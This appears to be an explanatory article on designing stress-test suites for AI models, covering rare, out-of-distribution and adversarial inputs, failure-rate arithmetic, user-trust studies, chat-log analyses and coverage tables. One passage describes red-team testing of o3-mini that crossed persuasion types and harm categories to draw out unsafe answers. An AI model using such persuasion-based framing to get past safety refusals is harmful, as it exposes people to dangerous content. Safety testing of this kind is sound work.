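# Building stress tests for AI models: rare, adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs in language, vision and code

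## What a stress-test suite is

A stress-test suite is a set of test inputs that a team chooses because a model might fail on them, regardless of how often they occur in use. The model may be a large language model, which reads text and answers in text, including program code. It may also be a vision-language model (VLM), which Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, defines as a function from visual and textual inputs to an output that is often text. A suite for such models might contain a request with two plausible readings, a screenshot in which a pop-up hides half of an error message, and a programming task that depends on a function whose arguments changed in the latest release.

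### Typical inputs and difficult inputs

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are meant to cover typical inputs. In the classic procedure, developers split one collection of data at random, train the model on the larger part and measure its accuracy on the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the result as a contract about average performance on future data from the same source. If that source resembles a product's traffic, the average is a reasonable estimate of how often users will get a good answer.

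Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to which inputs fail. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested two language models they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On held-out sentences containing a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. They then wrote sentences in which a few neutral words separate the negation from the praise, such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff". The same models failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of these. The new sentences were about airlines, so the change of subject may account for part of the gap, but the held-out scores did not reveal that gap.

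A good average score is also not enough to predict how a model will behave on other data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using a slightly different selection of near-interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a developer could have inferred almost nothing about a predictor's rank on non-British participants from its rank on British ones.

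A stress-test suite can expose such differences because its builders went looking for them. The same selection makes its score unusable as an estimate of how often the model fails in use. To see why, write P for the reference distribution: the stated population of inputs, usually a product's traffic over some period. Sort the inputs into kinds, let P(k) be the share of kind k, and let r(k) be the model's failure rate on that kind. The deployment failure rate, which is the share of real requests on which the model fails, is then

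R = Σ P(k) · r(k), summed over all kinds.

A suite replaces P(k), the share of real requests that are of kind k, with shares w(k) that its builders chose. Its score, the share of tests passed, is at best an estimate of 1 − Σ w(k) · r(k), where r(k) is the failure rate on requests of kind k. Suppose that 99% of requests are routine and fail 1% of the time, and the other 1% fail 40% of the time. Users meet a failure in about 1.4% of requests, but a suite with equal numbers of both kinds would give a score of 79.5%. Both figures are correct, but converting one into the other requires knowing the shares P(k). Even then, the conversion works only if the tests of each kind are about as hard as the real requests of that kind, and hand-picked cases seldom are.

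OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its models and describe their tests, illustrate this difference. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained that recent models passed its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly, so the set no longer registered small changes. It introduced a harder set drawn from production-like conversations. In the later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warned that error rates on the harder set are "not representative of average production traffic", because it had built the set around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The harder set is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a customer will encounter errors.

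OpenAI states in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which limits what a high suite score can show. Any score, whether on typical or difficult inputs, can also mean two things, which NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, and for a suite it means little until the builders have defined what counts as similar.

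### Long-tail, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

A long-tail input belongs to a kind k that is rare under P, meaning that P(k) < λ for some threshold λ the team states in advance, such as one request in 500. The threshold applies to kinds rather than individual requests because nearly every long request is unique, so its own probability is close to zero. Rare kinds can be common together. For example, 500 kinds that each make up 0.1% of traffic account for half of it.

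An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a distribution Q that differs from P. The term describes the input's source, so a single input from Q may look just like one from P. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test set for vision-language models, separates two ways Q can differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when phone photographs replace clean scans. Under semantic shift, the correct answers are new, as when users ask a classifier about a product that did not exist when the developers collected the data.

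An adversarial input is one that somebody found or altered by searching for cases that a model gets wrong. If f is the model and C a pool of candidates, the search looks for members of the set A(f) = {x in C : f(x) is wrong}. The search need not involve an attacker. Unlike the other definitions, this one depends on f, so the set changes when the model is replaced. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a case of this mathematically, using pairs of small networks that differed only in their random weights and had indistinguishable error on P. A slight shift of the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly tripled that error and left the other network's almost unchanged.

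The definitions are based on frequency, source and method of selection, so one input can meet several of them. In the examples below, P is a month of requests to a software company's support assistant, which also reads screenshots and writes short scripts.

| Kind | Field | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail | Language | A customer asks how to divide one subscription between two firms after a company splits | Also adversarial, if a tester kept it because the model got it wrong |
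| Long-tail | Vision | A screenshot in which a chat window hides half of the error message | Also OOD, if a script draws the window in places where users' windows never sit |
| Long-tail | Code | A script that calls an export function few customers use | Also adversarial, if a search over all functions picked this one for its failures |
| OOD | Language | Requests from a hospital's help desk, full of clinical shorthand | Also long-tail, if a few present customers write this way |
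| OOD | Vision | Phone photographs of a monitor, taken from a public web forum | Also long-tail, if some customers send such photographs |
| OOD | Code | Tasks for a library version that came out after the month in question | None yet; the tasks become ordinary once customers upgrade |
| Adversarial | Language | A rewording of the common refund question that a search kept because the model then answered wrongly | Often none: the wording may be quite ordinary |
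| Adversarial | Vision | A crop of an everyday screenshot that makes the model misread a number | Also OOD, if no customer crops images that way |
| Adversarial | Code | A routine task in which a search renamed the variables until the model's script failed | All three, if the names follow a rare style and a generator supplied them |

Published test sets also mix these kinds of input. Lin and colleagues call their items OOD, but they picked the hard ones by keeping image-category pairs that two image-matching models both scored or ranked poorly. By the definitions above, that selection is partly adversarial, though it was made against models other than those under test.

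### Why the reference distribution has to be stated

Research papers often call an input "out of distribution" (OOD) when it differs from the training data. *LUNA* (2023) defines this formally, counting an input as in distribution if its probability is at least λ and out of distribution otherwise. For most deployed models, nobody outside the developer can apply this rule. Developers rarely disclose their training data, which can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Shi, Ajith and colleagues note in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives the size of these datasets as the main reason for the shortage of work on OOD detection for such models. Knowing only the data from the last stage of training is not enough either, because earlier, broader training may have included the test data. In that case,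 *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes, a fall in accuracy reflects the distance from both bodies of data combined.

Researchers have found ways to make sure an input is new to a model, but each has a drawback. One is to train their own model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories with essentially no misspellings, so a typo is certain to be new to it. The result does not carry over to commercial models. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, suspect that typos are fairly common in the training text of large models, which would make the same misspelling out-of-distribution for one model and ordinary for another. A second way is to use only text that appeared after a model's training ended, but *LUNA* notes that such collections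 soon go out of date as new models arrive.

For closed models, Lin and colleagues infer the shift from behaviour. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 26% less accurate on their hard items than on ordinary ones, and most of the other models were 20% to 30% less accurate. This is the weakest of the three inferences, since an item can be hard even for a model trained on thousands like it. Their evidence is better for open models, where they could estimate the overlap with the training data.

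A team that builds a suite for a product mostly doesn't need to know whether an input was missing from the model's training data. It can define P as, for example, all requests to the support assistant in September, and call an input OOD if it comes from somewhere else. A colleague with access to the logs can then draw a sample and check whether clinical shorthand is absent from it, but no one can check the training data in the same way. Under this definition, the OOD label doesn't show whether a failure came from missing training data or from the difficulty of the input. This matters little for a release decision, because the user gets the wrong answer either way. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that the performance of large models can still drop abruptly when inputs shift to a different language or highly specialised jargon.

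### CheckList and the parts of a test

Much of current practice in writing such tests goes back to CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. They borrowed the practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs from software engineering. A CheckList suite is a grid in which the rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and the columns are three types of test. The examples below come from their test of Google's commercial sentiment service, which rated text as positive, negative or neutral.

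A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers that checks one behaviour. For example, a sentiment service should label "I didn't love the food" as negative. The researchers generated such sentences from a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, and the service failed on 76.4% of them. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the output. Replacing one place name with another in messages to an airline changed the service's prediction in 20.8% of cases. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a message should never make its rating more positive, but adding such negative phrases did so 34.6% of the time.

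These figures describe systems from 2019 and are now of historical value. The accompanying user study remains more relevant. Eighteen practitioners, in three equal groups, had two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing or more serious. Those given a list of capabilities to consider found 5.5, and those also given templates for generating sentences found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain came from the list.

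Templates are slow to write. In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) put the time at about an hour for five to seven templates, and had language models write them instead. Template sentences may also follow a different distribution from the original data, as Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) caution in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*. A test meant only to check negation may therefore also be an OOD test.

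Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is correct. It may be a gold answer, a program's tests, a rule, a person or a grading model. Minimum functionality tests use gold answers, while invariance and directional tests need only a rule about how two outputs should relate, so they can run on unlabelled real messages.

Both of these types rely on a perturbation, a controlled change to an input whose effect on the correct answer is known. The changed input, or twin, differs from the original in one property, so any difference in the result points to that property. Zheng and Saparov made twins of school arithmetic problems. In one, Elsa has 5 cars, Anna has 2 more, and the question is how many they have together. The answer is still 12 if two letters in "cars" are swapped or the first sentence is repeated. But repetition can sometimes change the answer. They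 mention the sentence "A man walked into the bar", which may put two men in the bar when repeated. The original answer is then wrong, and a model that correctly counts the second man would be marked wrong.

Severity is the strength of a perturbation on a stated, measured scale. Zheng and Saparov swapped neighbouring letters in a word with 10% probability and replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms with 20% probability. They chose the higher rate for synonyms so that both perturbations changed a comparable number of words. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell by 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points with typos and by 9.7 to 12.2 with synonyms. If the synonym version had altered five times as many words, the comparison would not show which change is harder for the model. For images, ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise and other damage, provides such a scale.

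A slice is a named subset of inputs that share a property, such as all screenshots with part of the text covered. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described three forms of stress test: comparing slices, drawing inputs from a different distribution, and comparing twins. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists the same three as the common ones.

To build a suite, the team first states P and lists the kinds of input that the suite must contain, because a collection of remembered failures doesn't show which kinds are missing. It then writes tests for each kind. After that it searches for failures that nobody thought of, by hand or with other models, and adds them to the suite. The team has to validate the tests before measuring the model, since a wrong gold answer can make a correct response count as a mistake. It measures only with the tests that pass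 validation, reports each slice separately with its uncertainty, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model.

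## How much rare inputs matter to users

One argument for building a stress-test suite is that rare inputs, taken together, cause most of the failures that users meet. Whether they do depends on each slice's share of traffic, the model's failure rate on it, and how much a failure there costs the user. Adding a cost c(k) to the formula for the deployment failure rate gives the average cost of failure per request:

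C = Σ P(k) · r(k) · c(k), summed over all slices.

Rare inputs dominate if the rare slices supply more than half of this sum.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant reads messages and screenshots, writes code, and receives 1,000,000 requests a month. Most requests are ordinary. The rest are ambiguous requests, degraded screenshots (blurred, cropped or partly covered), and coding tasks that need a rarely used application programming interface (API), the set of functions through which one program uses another. If every failure is equally serious, we can measure the total harm by counting failures.

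| Slice | Requests | Failure rate | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 19% |
| Ambiguous | 60,000 | 15% | 9,000 | 38% |
| Degraded screenshots | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 | 26% |
| Rare API use | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 17% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.35% | 23,500 | 100% |

The three rarer slices make up 10% of the traffic and 81% of the failures. On average they fail 19% of the time, which is 38 times the ordinary rate. Ordinary requests outnumber them nine to one, so the rarer slices cause most failures as long as they fail more than nine times as often. If the ordinary failure rate rose past 2.1% and the other rates stayed the same, ordinary requests would cause more failures than the rarer slices combined. Rare inputs therefore cause most failures only when a model is already very reliable on routine work.

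The answer also depends on where the team draws the line between ordinary and rare requests. Ambiguous requests make up 6% of traffic, so a team could reasonably count them as ordinary. The ordinary slice would then hold 57% of the failures, without any change in the model or its users. None of the three slices is rare by a threshold such as one request in 500, but each contains many kinds of request that are. A team testing the claim on its own product has to define the slices before looking at the results.

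Google has long said that about 15% of the searches it receives each day are new to it. A new query can still belong to a very common kind, so this figure doesn't show that a 10% share for rarer inputs is too low. For example, someone who asks for the weather in a small village may be the first to type those exact words, but the request is still easy to answer. The figure also doesn't measure r(k), so it supports testing on unseen wordings more than it supports the claim about failures.

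### Repeated use and long tasks

A failure rate of 2.35% can affect most regular users because they make many requests. If each request fails independently with probability q, a user who makes n requests encounters at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If regular users make 50 requests a month, about 70% of them will encounter a failure each month. Without the rarer tenth of the traffic, the failure rate would be 0.5% and that share would fall to about 22%.

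This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which treats every user as drawing from the same mix of requests. In practice, a person who uploads blurred screenshots tends to upload many of them. Suppose that 20,000 users make 50 requests each, and that 2,000 of them send all of the rarer requests and nothing else. Nearly all of those 2,000 meet a failure, with an average of 9.5 each. The other 18,000 send only ordinary requests, and 22% of them meet at least one failure. About 30% of all users then meet at least one failure, although the total for the month is still 23,500 failures.

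For a given average failure rate, clustering always lowers the share of users affected. A user's chance of avoiding failure, (1 − q)ⁿ, is a convex function of q, so differences in failure rate between users raise the average chance of avoiding it. Clustering also makes the experience of the unlucky group much worse. A team that tracks only the share of users affected would prefer the clustered case and overlook 2,000 people for whom nearly one request in five fails. Failures can also concentrate on a few input values, such as a single product name, and the users who depend on that product then see most of the failures.

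Small failure rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the result, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a hundred-step task 37%. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, has called the climb from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability a "march of nines". Longer tasks are also more likely to include a rare input. If each step resembled a random request from the example, a ten-step task would include at least one of the rarer kinds 65% of the time. Ten-step tasks overall would succeed 79% of the time, compared with 95% if every step were ordinary.

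These products assume that the model never recovers from a mistake. An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and tries again will do better than the formula predicts. But if the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction in the first step, it gets no error message, and everything it does afterward may be correct work on the wrong task.

### What an error costs in trust

So far, every failure has counted as equally harmful. If a failure on an ordinary request did a little over four times as much harm as one on a rarer request, ordinary requests would account for most of the total harm even if they failed only 0.5% of the time. Part of that harm is lost trust, since people who have seen an error may later ignore correct answers.

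In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to measure how confident errors affect users' trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. The control group saw confidence scores that were reliable throughout. A second group saw five wrong answers in a row with high confidence, starting at the eleventh question. Afterwards, this group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%.

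A single confidently wrong answer had a much weaker effect. The estimated drop was half a cent and not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The simulated system was right only 70% of the time even when its confidence scores were accurate, so participants were used to errors, and one more may not have stood out. Users of current models see fewer errors on routine questions, so a single one may be more noticeable to them.

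Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, came closer to that position. They showed 68 participants a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions and planted an error in the third. Trust fell immediately and recovered far more slowly than the participants' ratings of how reliable each answer was. Recovery did not differ among the three remedies they tried, which were confidence scores, an explanation of what the system can do, and a way for users to give feedback and exercise control. Together with the betting game, this suggests that an isolated error does more damage when the answers around it are correct. The comparison is loose because one study recorded bets and the other recorded opinions, and 68 people divided among three remedies is a small sample.

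Some errors also matter more to users than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 participants played the part of military operators or social-media moderators and watched an AI system classify 14 images. The system made at most one mistake, always a false alarm. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. When the mistake came last, average trust was 2.72 if the mistake was severe and 3.35 if it was minor. The only significant differences between individual conditions were in the military setting. How much a given failure rate matters may therefore depend on the product, so c(k) has to come from the product's own users.

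Whether users recognise the error matters most for the claim about rare inputs. In four experiments by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, people relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it make "blatant" mistakes, meaning those that even people with little expertise confidently recognise as mistakes. Failures on ordinary requests are probably blatant more often than failures on rare ones. Most customers can tell that an assistant has got the date of their invoice wrong, but few can tell that a script passes an outdated argument to an obscure function. Ordinary failures therefore reduce trust more. The script error may still be more harmful, because nobody catches it before the script runs.

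When an AI system makes a mistake, people also lose some trust in other AI systems. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalise more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. Earlier research found that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. In two studies with 1,199 participants, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, by Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, examined how far this depends on whether people regard the algorithm or the human as the conventional choice.

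All of this assumes that users find out about the error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants, with and without feedback on whether their statements were true. Without feedback, participants' reliance on an assistant was unrelated to its quality, although in one experiment they could tell that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often. Participants also rated language models as more reliable, likeable and persuasive than human advisers, which seems to conflict with the finding that people are harsher on machines. Both can be true if people start with more confidence in a model and lose more of it when they see a mistake. Most users get no feedback outside the laboratory, so the betting game and the planted error probably overstate how much trust a typical failure destroys.

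### What chat logs and complaints show

Records of real use are a more direct test, and the published ones mostly point towards ordinary faults. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for releasing their chats. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, marked 63% of the conversations as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most common patterns were users leaving abruptly, plausible answers to something other than what the user wanted, and wrong answers stated with complete confidence.

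Potts and Sudhof did not sort the conversations by how rare the requests were, but the failure rate alone limits the share of failures that rare requests can explain. Even if the rarest 10% of conversations, by any definition, had all failed, they would account for only 10,000 of the 62,557 failures, or 16%. If the labels are right, at least 84% of the failures came from more common requests, so the claim that rare inputs dominate is false for these models.

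However, the models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. To see how well the result held up, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations from the collection and had four newer models answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Because the messages were the same, the change came entirely from the models. At the old rate, the rarest tenth of messages could have caused at most 24% of the failures. At the new rate, it could in principle have caused all of them, though the newer answers do not show that it did. This reflects the threshold in the worked example, because the remaining failures can concentrate in the tail as routine performance improves.

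Some ordinary faults have persisted or grown, though. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered an underspecified request without asking for a needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5%. It gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%. This second fault has little to do with rare inputs, and a suite of only unusual requests could easily miss it.

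The labels deserve some caution. Opus 4.6 assigned them from a summary of signals in each conversation, such as a correction or an expression of frustration, without rereading the conversation. It agreed with a second model, GPT-5.4, on the type of failure in 94% of cases, but both models could still disagree with the user. Most of the conversations contain only one user message, and a person who leaves after one answer may have got what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof also left out conversations that WildChat's own labels marked as too ambiguous to classify, which removes some of the inputs that a stress-test suite would include.

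Complaints show what users mind enough to mention. For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) recruited people in the United States to hold 776 ten-minute conversations with seven voice assistants. Of the 741 participants who left comments, 621 complained about something or suggested an improvement, and a language model sorted their comments into 25 overlapping categories. Of these 621, 42.8% mentioned a robotic speaking style, 18.8% stilted conversation and 17.2% excessive length, and 56.7% mentioned at least one of the three. (The paper also gives 78.9%, which appears to count a comment once for each of these faults it mentions.) By comparison, 23.7% mentioned a task the assistant had failed to carry out, and 4.7% mentioned incorrect or unreliable information.

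These complaints are good evidence that a voice assistant can annoy people on ordinary requests. They are weaker evidence about rare inputs, because the study contained few of them. When the researchers turned real chats into scenarios for part of the study, they rejected any that required specialised knowledge, visual aids or external tools. The complaint about a robotic voice also doesn't apply to text assistants. The researchers told participants to be critical and to reserve the top ratings for exceptional quality, which probably drew out minor irritations. How often people mention a fault also doesn't measure how much it matters to them. Overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with ratings of task effectiveness (0.78) and response quality (0.77) than of naturalness (0.63). In the formula, the conversational faults had a high frequency and, by this measure, a lower cost.

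*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found little sign that badly written requests cause most user dissatisfaction. An automatic detector picked out messages in the WildChat collection whose answers had led to a correction, a rephrasing or another sign of dissatisfaction. These messages scored no lower for quality than random ones. In a second collection, LMSYS, where people mainly came to compare models, they scored slightly lower. Refusals explained little of the dissatisfaction in either collection, since they made up less than 3% of responses. But a well-written request can still be rare, so the quality scores don't show whether rare requests cause dissatisfaction. The detector was also crude, finding only 36% of the messages that contained feedback in conversations the researchers had labelled by hand.

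Any detector that relies on the text is unlikely to do much better, because users do not always write down what they feel. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. The best method they tested for identifying those messages automatically had an average precision of 33.2%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. A team that wants to know which slices its failures come from should therefore draw requests at random from its traffic and check the answers, whether or not anyone complained.

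## Deciding what the suite must cover

Before anyone writes tests, the team needs a list of slices. Each entry should have a name, an estimate of the slice's share of traffic, a note on the consequences of a failure, and a membership rule clear enough that two people would sort the same requests the same way. For example, "screenshots in which another window covers part of the error message" is clear enough, but "difficult screenshots" is too vague.

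### Where slices come from

Support tickets and incident reports are a good starting point because they describe failures that hurt someone, which helps the team estimate c(k), the cost of a failure. The team has to generalise from them. For example, a ticket about one customer's invoice may suggest a slice of images in which the total is cut off. But tickets cover only the failures a user noticed and bothered to report, and most failures in the WildChat conversations drew no overt complaint.

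Sampled traffic includes requests that nobody complained about, and it gives the shares P(k). The team should sample whole conversations, not just opening messages, because models have to handle follow-up messages too. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, and in 30 of them the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer, such as a correction or a rephrasing.

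Even a large random sample leaves out rare kinds of request. If a kind makes up one request in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of missing it entirely. Clustering the traffic by topic doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues sorted 32,847 Amazon reviews into five clusters that closely matched the product categories, and the smallest cluster still held 3,530 reviews. Logs also omit requests that users have given up making. A customer who has learned that the assistant can't read photographs will stop sending them, so a kind of request may be rare in the logs because the model often fails on it.

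The input specification describes what the product accepts, such as file types, message lengths, languages and library versions. Testers can use it to find slices that have no traffic yet, including the longest permitted message, an image with a transparent background, and the oldest supported version of a library. It is less useful for a text box that accepts anything, and it doesn't cover what users do when they ignore the instructions.

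Domain experts know which rare requests matter. An accountant will think of a refund that crosses a tax year, even if the logs contain only one. But Xing and colleagues note that even experienced experts struggle to list every scenario, and that an hour's work on templates typically covers only one or two capabilities. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) adds that people's cognitive biases limit which failures they find. Experts may also concentrate on what is difficult for people, which isn't always difficult for a model.

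Published failure taxonomies can fill some of these gaps, as the list of capabilities did in the CheckList user study. But their categories tend to be generic, and the models that inspired them may be several generations old. A team should use the taxonomies to check its own list for omissions, then look for evidence that each borrowed category matters for its product.

### Finding slices among the failures

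Once a team has a few hundred failed cases, it can search them for slices that no one has suggested. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first turns each failure into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It embeds the question along with a description of the error, because questions alone would cluster by topic. Two failed requests about invoices may have little in common if the model misread a date in one and invented a refund rule in the other.

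A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of failures. A language model names each group from a few failures at its centre and some at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly, which helps keep the name from being too broad. Depending on the target model, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group, so a team would have to read many of its failures one by one. In images, an error may also be confined to one region. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model helps propose failure patterns, which a vision-language model then checks against specific regions.

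At this stage, the name of a cluster is only a hypothesis about where the model fails. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a search returns only the other 10%, the classifier seems to fail on all such pictures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often perform normally on the complete slice. To confirm a slice, the team must therefore collect new inputs that fit its name, without selecting for failures, and compare their failure rate with that of other inputs.

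Plumb and colleagues measured how well such searches work by training image classifiers to have known blind spots. The best of the four methods they compared, PlaneSpot, clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's internal representation of the images. On synthetic pictures of simple shapes, it found 88% of the planted blind spots, and about 2% of its top-ranked groups were false discoveries. On real photographs, it found only 48%, even with a more lenient definition of a match. The researchers couldn't count false discoveries there, because the classifiers might have had other blind spots. The synthetic blind spots were also unusually easy to find, since the classifiers' accuracy inside them was close to zero.

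When language models look for patterns in another model's behaviour, far more of their discoveries are false if nobody tests them statistically. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, asked models to find patterns such as dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries. The average share of false patterns ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the search method. Setting aside half of the queries to test the proposed patterns, and correcting for the number of proposals, reduced the false share to about 10%, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% for the same total number of queries.

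The correction uses e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when a pattern isn't real. If the team allows for K proposals and tolerates a share α of false patterns among those it keeps, it keeps the k strongest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th strongest has an e-value of at least K/(kα). With K = 20 and α = 0.1, a pattern kept alone needs an e-value of at least 200, while ten patterns kept together need at least 20 each.

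Small samples can suggest differences that aren't real and hide ones that are. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examined 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. In the half of the data used for discovery, 20 properties seemed to change the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. Only one of these differences stood out from those produced by randomly shuffling the property's labels, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on held-out questions. But in a simulation with 55 questions for discovery and 60 for confirmation, their main procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 4% of the time. A team should therefore collect more examples of an unconfirmed slice before dropping it.

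### Coverage tables

A coverage table lists the properties that the tests vary, called factors, and counts the tests for each combination of their values. Empty cells show where the suite has gaps. CheckList's grid of capabilities and test types is a simple example.

The most thorough design is full crossing, which tests every combination. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, used it to check whether a pre-release version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, refused harmful requests. Their tool, ASTRAL, combined 6 writing styles, 5 types of persuasion and 14 categories of harm, with 3 tests for each combination:

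6 × 5 × 14 × 3 = 1,260 inputs.

Three versions of this suite and a later one with 15 tests per combination contained 10,080 inputs in total and produced 87 confirmed unsafe answers. Every category had the same mix of styles and persuasion types, so categories could be compared directly. In the later suite, 29 of the 55 confirmed unsafe answers concerned politics and other controversial topics.

Even a full table can leave out a factor that matters. Only 2 of 15 confirmed failures were in that category among the inputs that the same version of the tool had written two months earlier, although the researchers ran both sets within days of each other. Arrieta and colleagues suspect that the news of January 2025, which the later inputs drew on, caused the difference, but the table had no factor for current events. About 45% of all inputs also triggered a policy-violation error, and the researchers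 think OpenAI's system blocked these before they reached the model. A coverage table should therefore count only the tests that the model answered.

Full crossing soon becomes expensive as the number of factors grows. Pairwise combination requires only that every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one test. With three factors of two values each, four tests can replace eight:

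| Test | Message | Screenshot | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Sharp | Common |
| 2 | Clear | Blurred | Rare |
| 3 | Ambiguous | Sharp | Rare |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Blurred | Common |

ASTRAL's 14 categories, 6 styles and 5 types of persuasion have 420 combinations, but 84 are enough to cover every pair of values. These 84 use each pair of category and style once, and rotate the types of persuasion so that every category and every style appears with all five. With three tests per combination, that makes 252 inputs instead of 1,260. The reduction grows with the number of factors. Five factors with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests can cover every pair.

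Pairwise combination can miss failures that depend on three factors at once. The small table above has no test in which an ambiguous message comes with a blurred screenshot and a rare API. The reduced ASTRAL design omits 336 of the 420 combinations, so it has only a one-in-five chance of covering a failure that needs one particular combination of all three factors. A team that suspects such an interaction has to add the combination by hand.

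The reduced design also gives weaker evidence about the pairs it covers. A language model may fail on only some of the inputs that combine the same two values, whereas many software faults recur every time. Suppose that requests with a certain style and category fail 10% of the time. The reduced design has three tests of that pair and a 27% chance of finding at least one failure. Full crossing has 15 such tests and a 79% chance. Some of the tests saved by dropping combinations are therefore better used to repeat the remaining combinations with different wording.

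### Dividing a budget of 1,200 tests

The team must also decide how many tests each slice gets. For the traffic example, in which 10% of requests caused 81% of failures, three ways of dividing 1,200 tests would look like this:

| Slice | By traffic | By expected loss | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,080 | 230 | 300 |
| Ambiguous | 72 | 460 | 300 |
| Degraded screenshots | 36 | 306 | 300 |
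| Rare API use | 12 | 204 | 300 |
| Failures the tests should find | 28 | 213 | 227 |

The last row assumes that the tests in each slice are as hard as real requests. If they are, allocating tests by traffic is the right choice for estimating the overall failure rate without reweighting. But it finds failures inefficiently, because 90% of the tests go to a slice where the team can expect to find about five failures. It also leaves only 12 tests for rare API use, too few to tell whether a new model has improved there.

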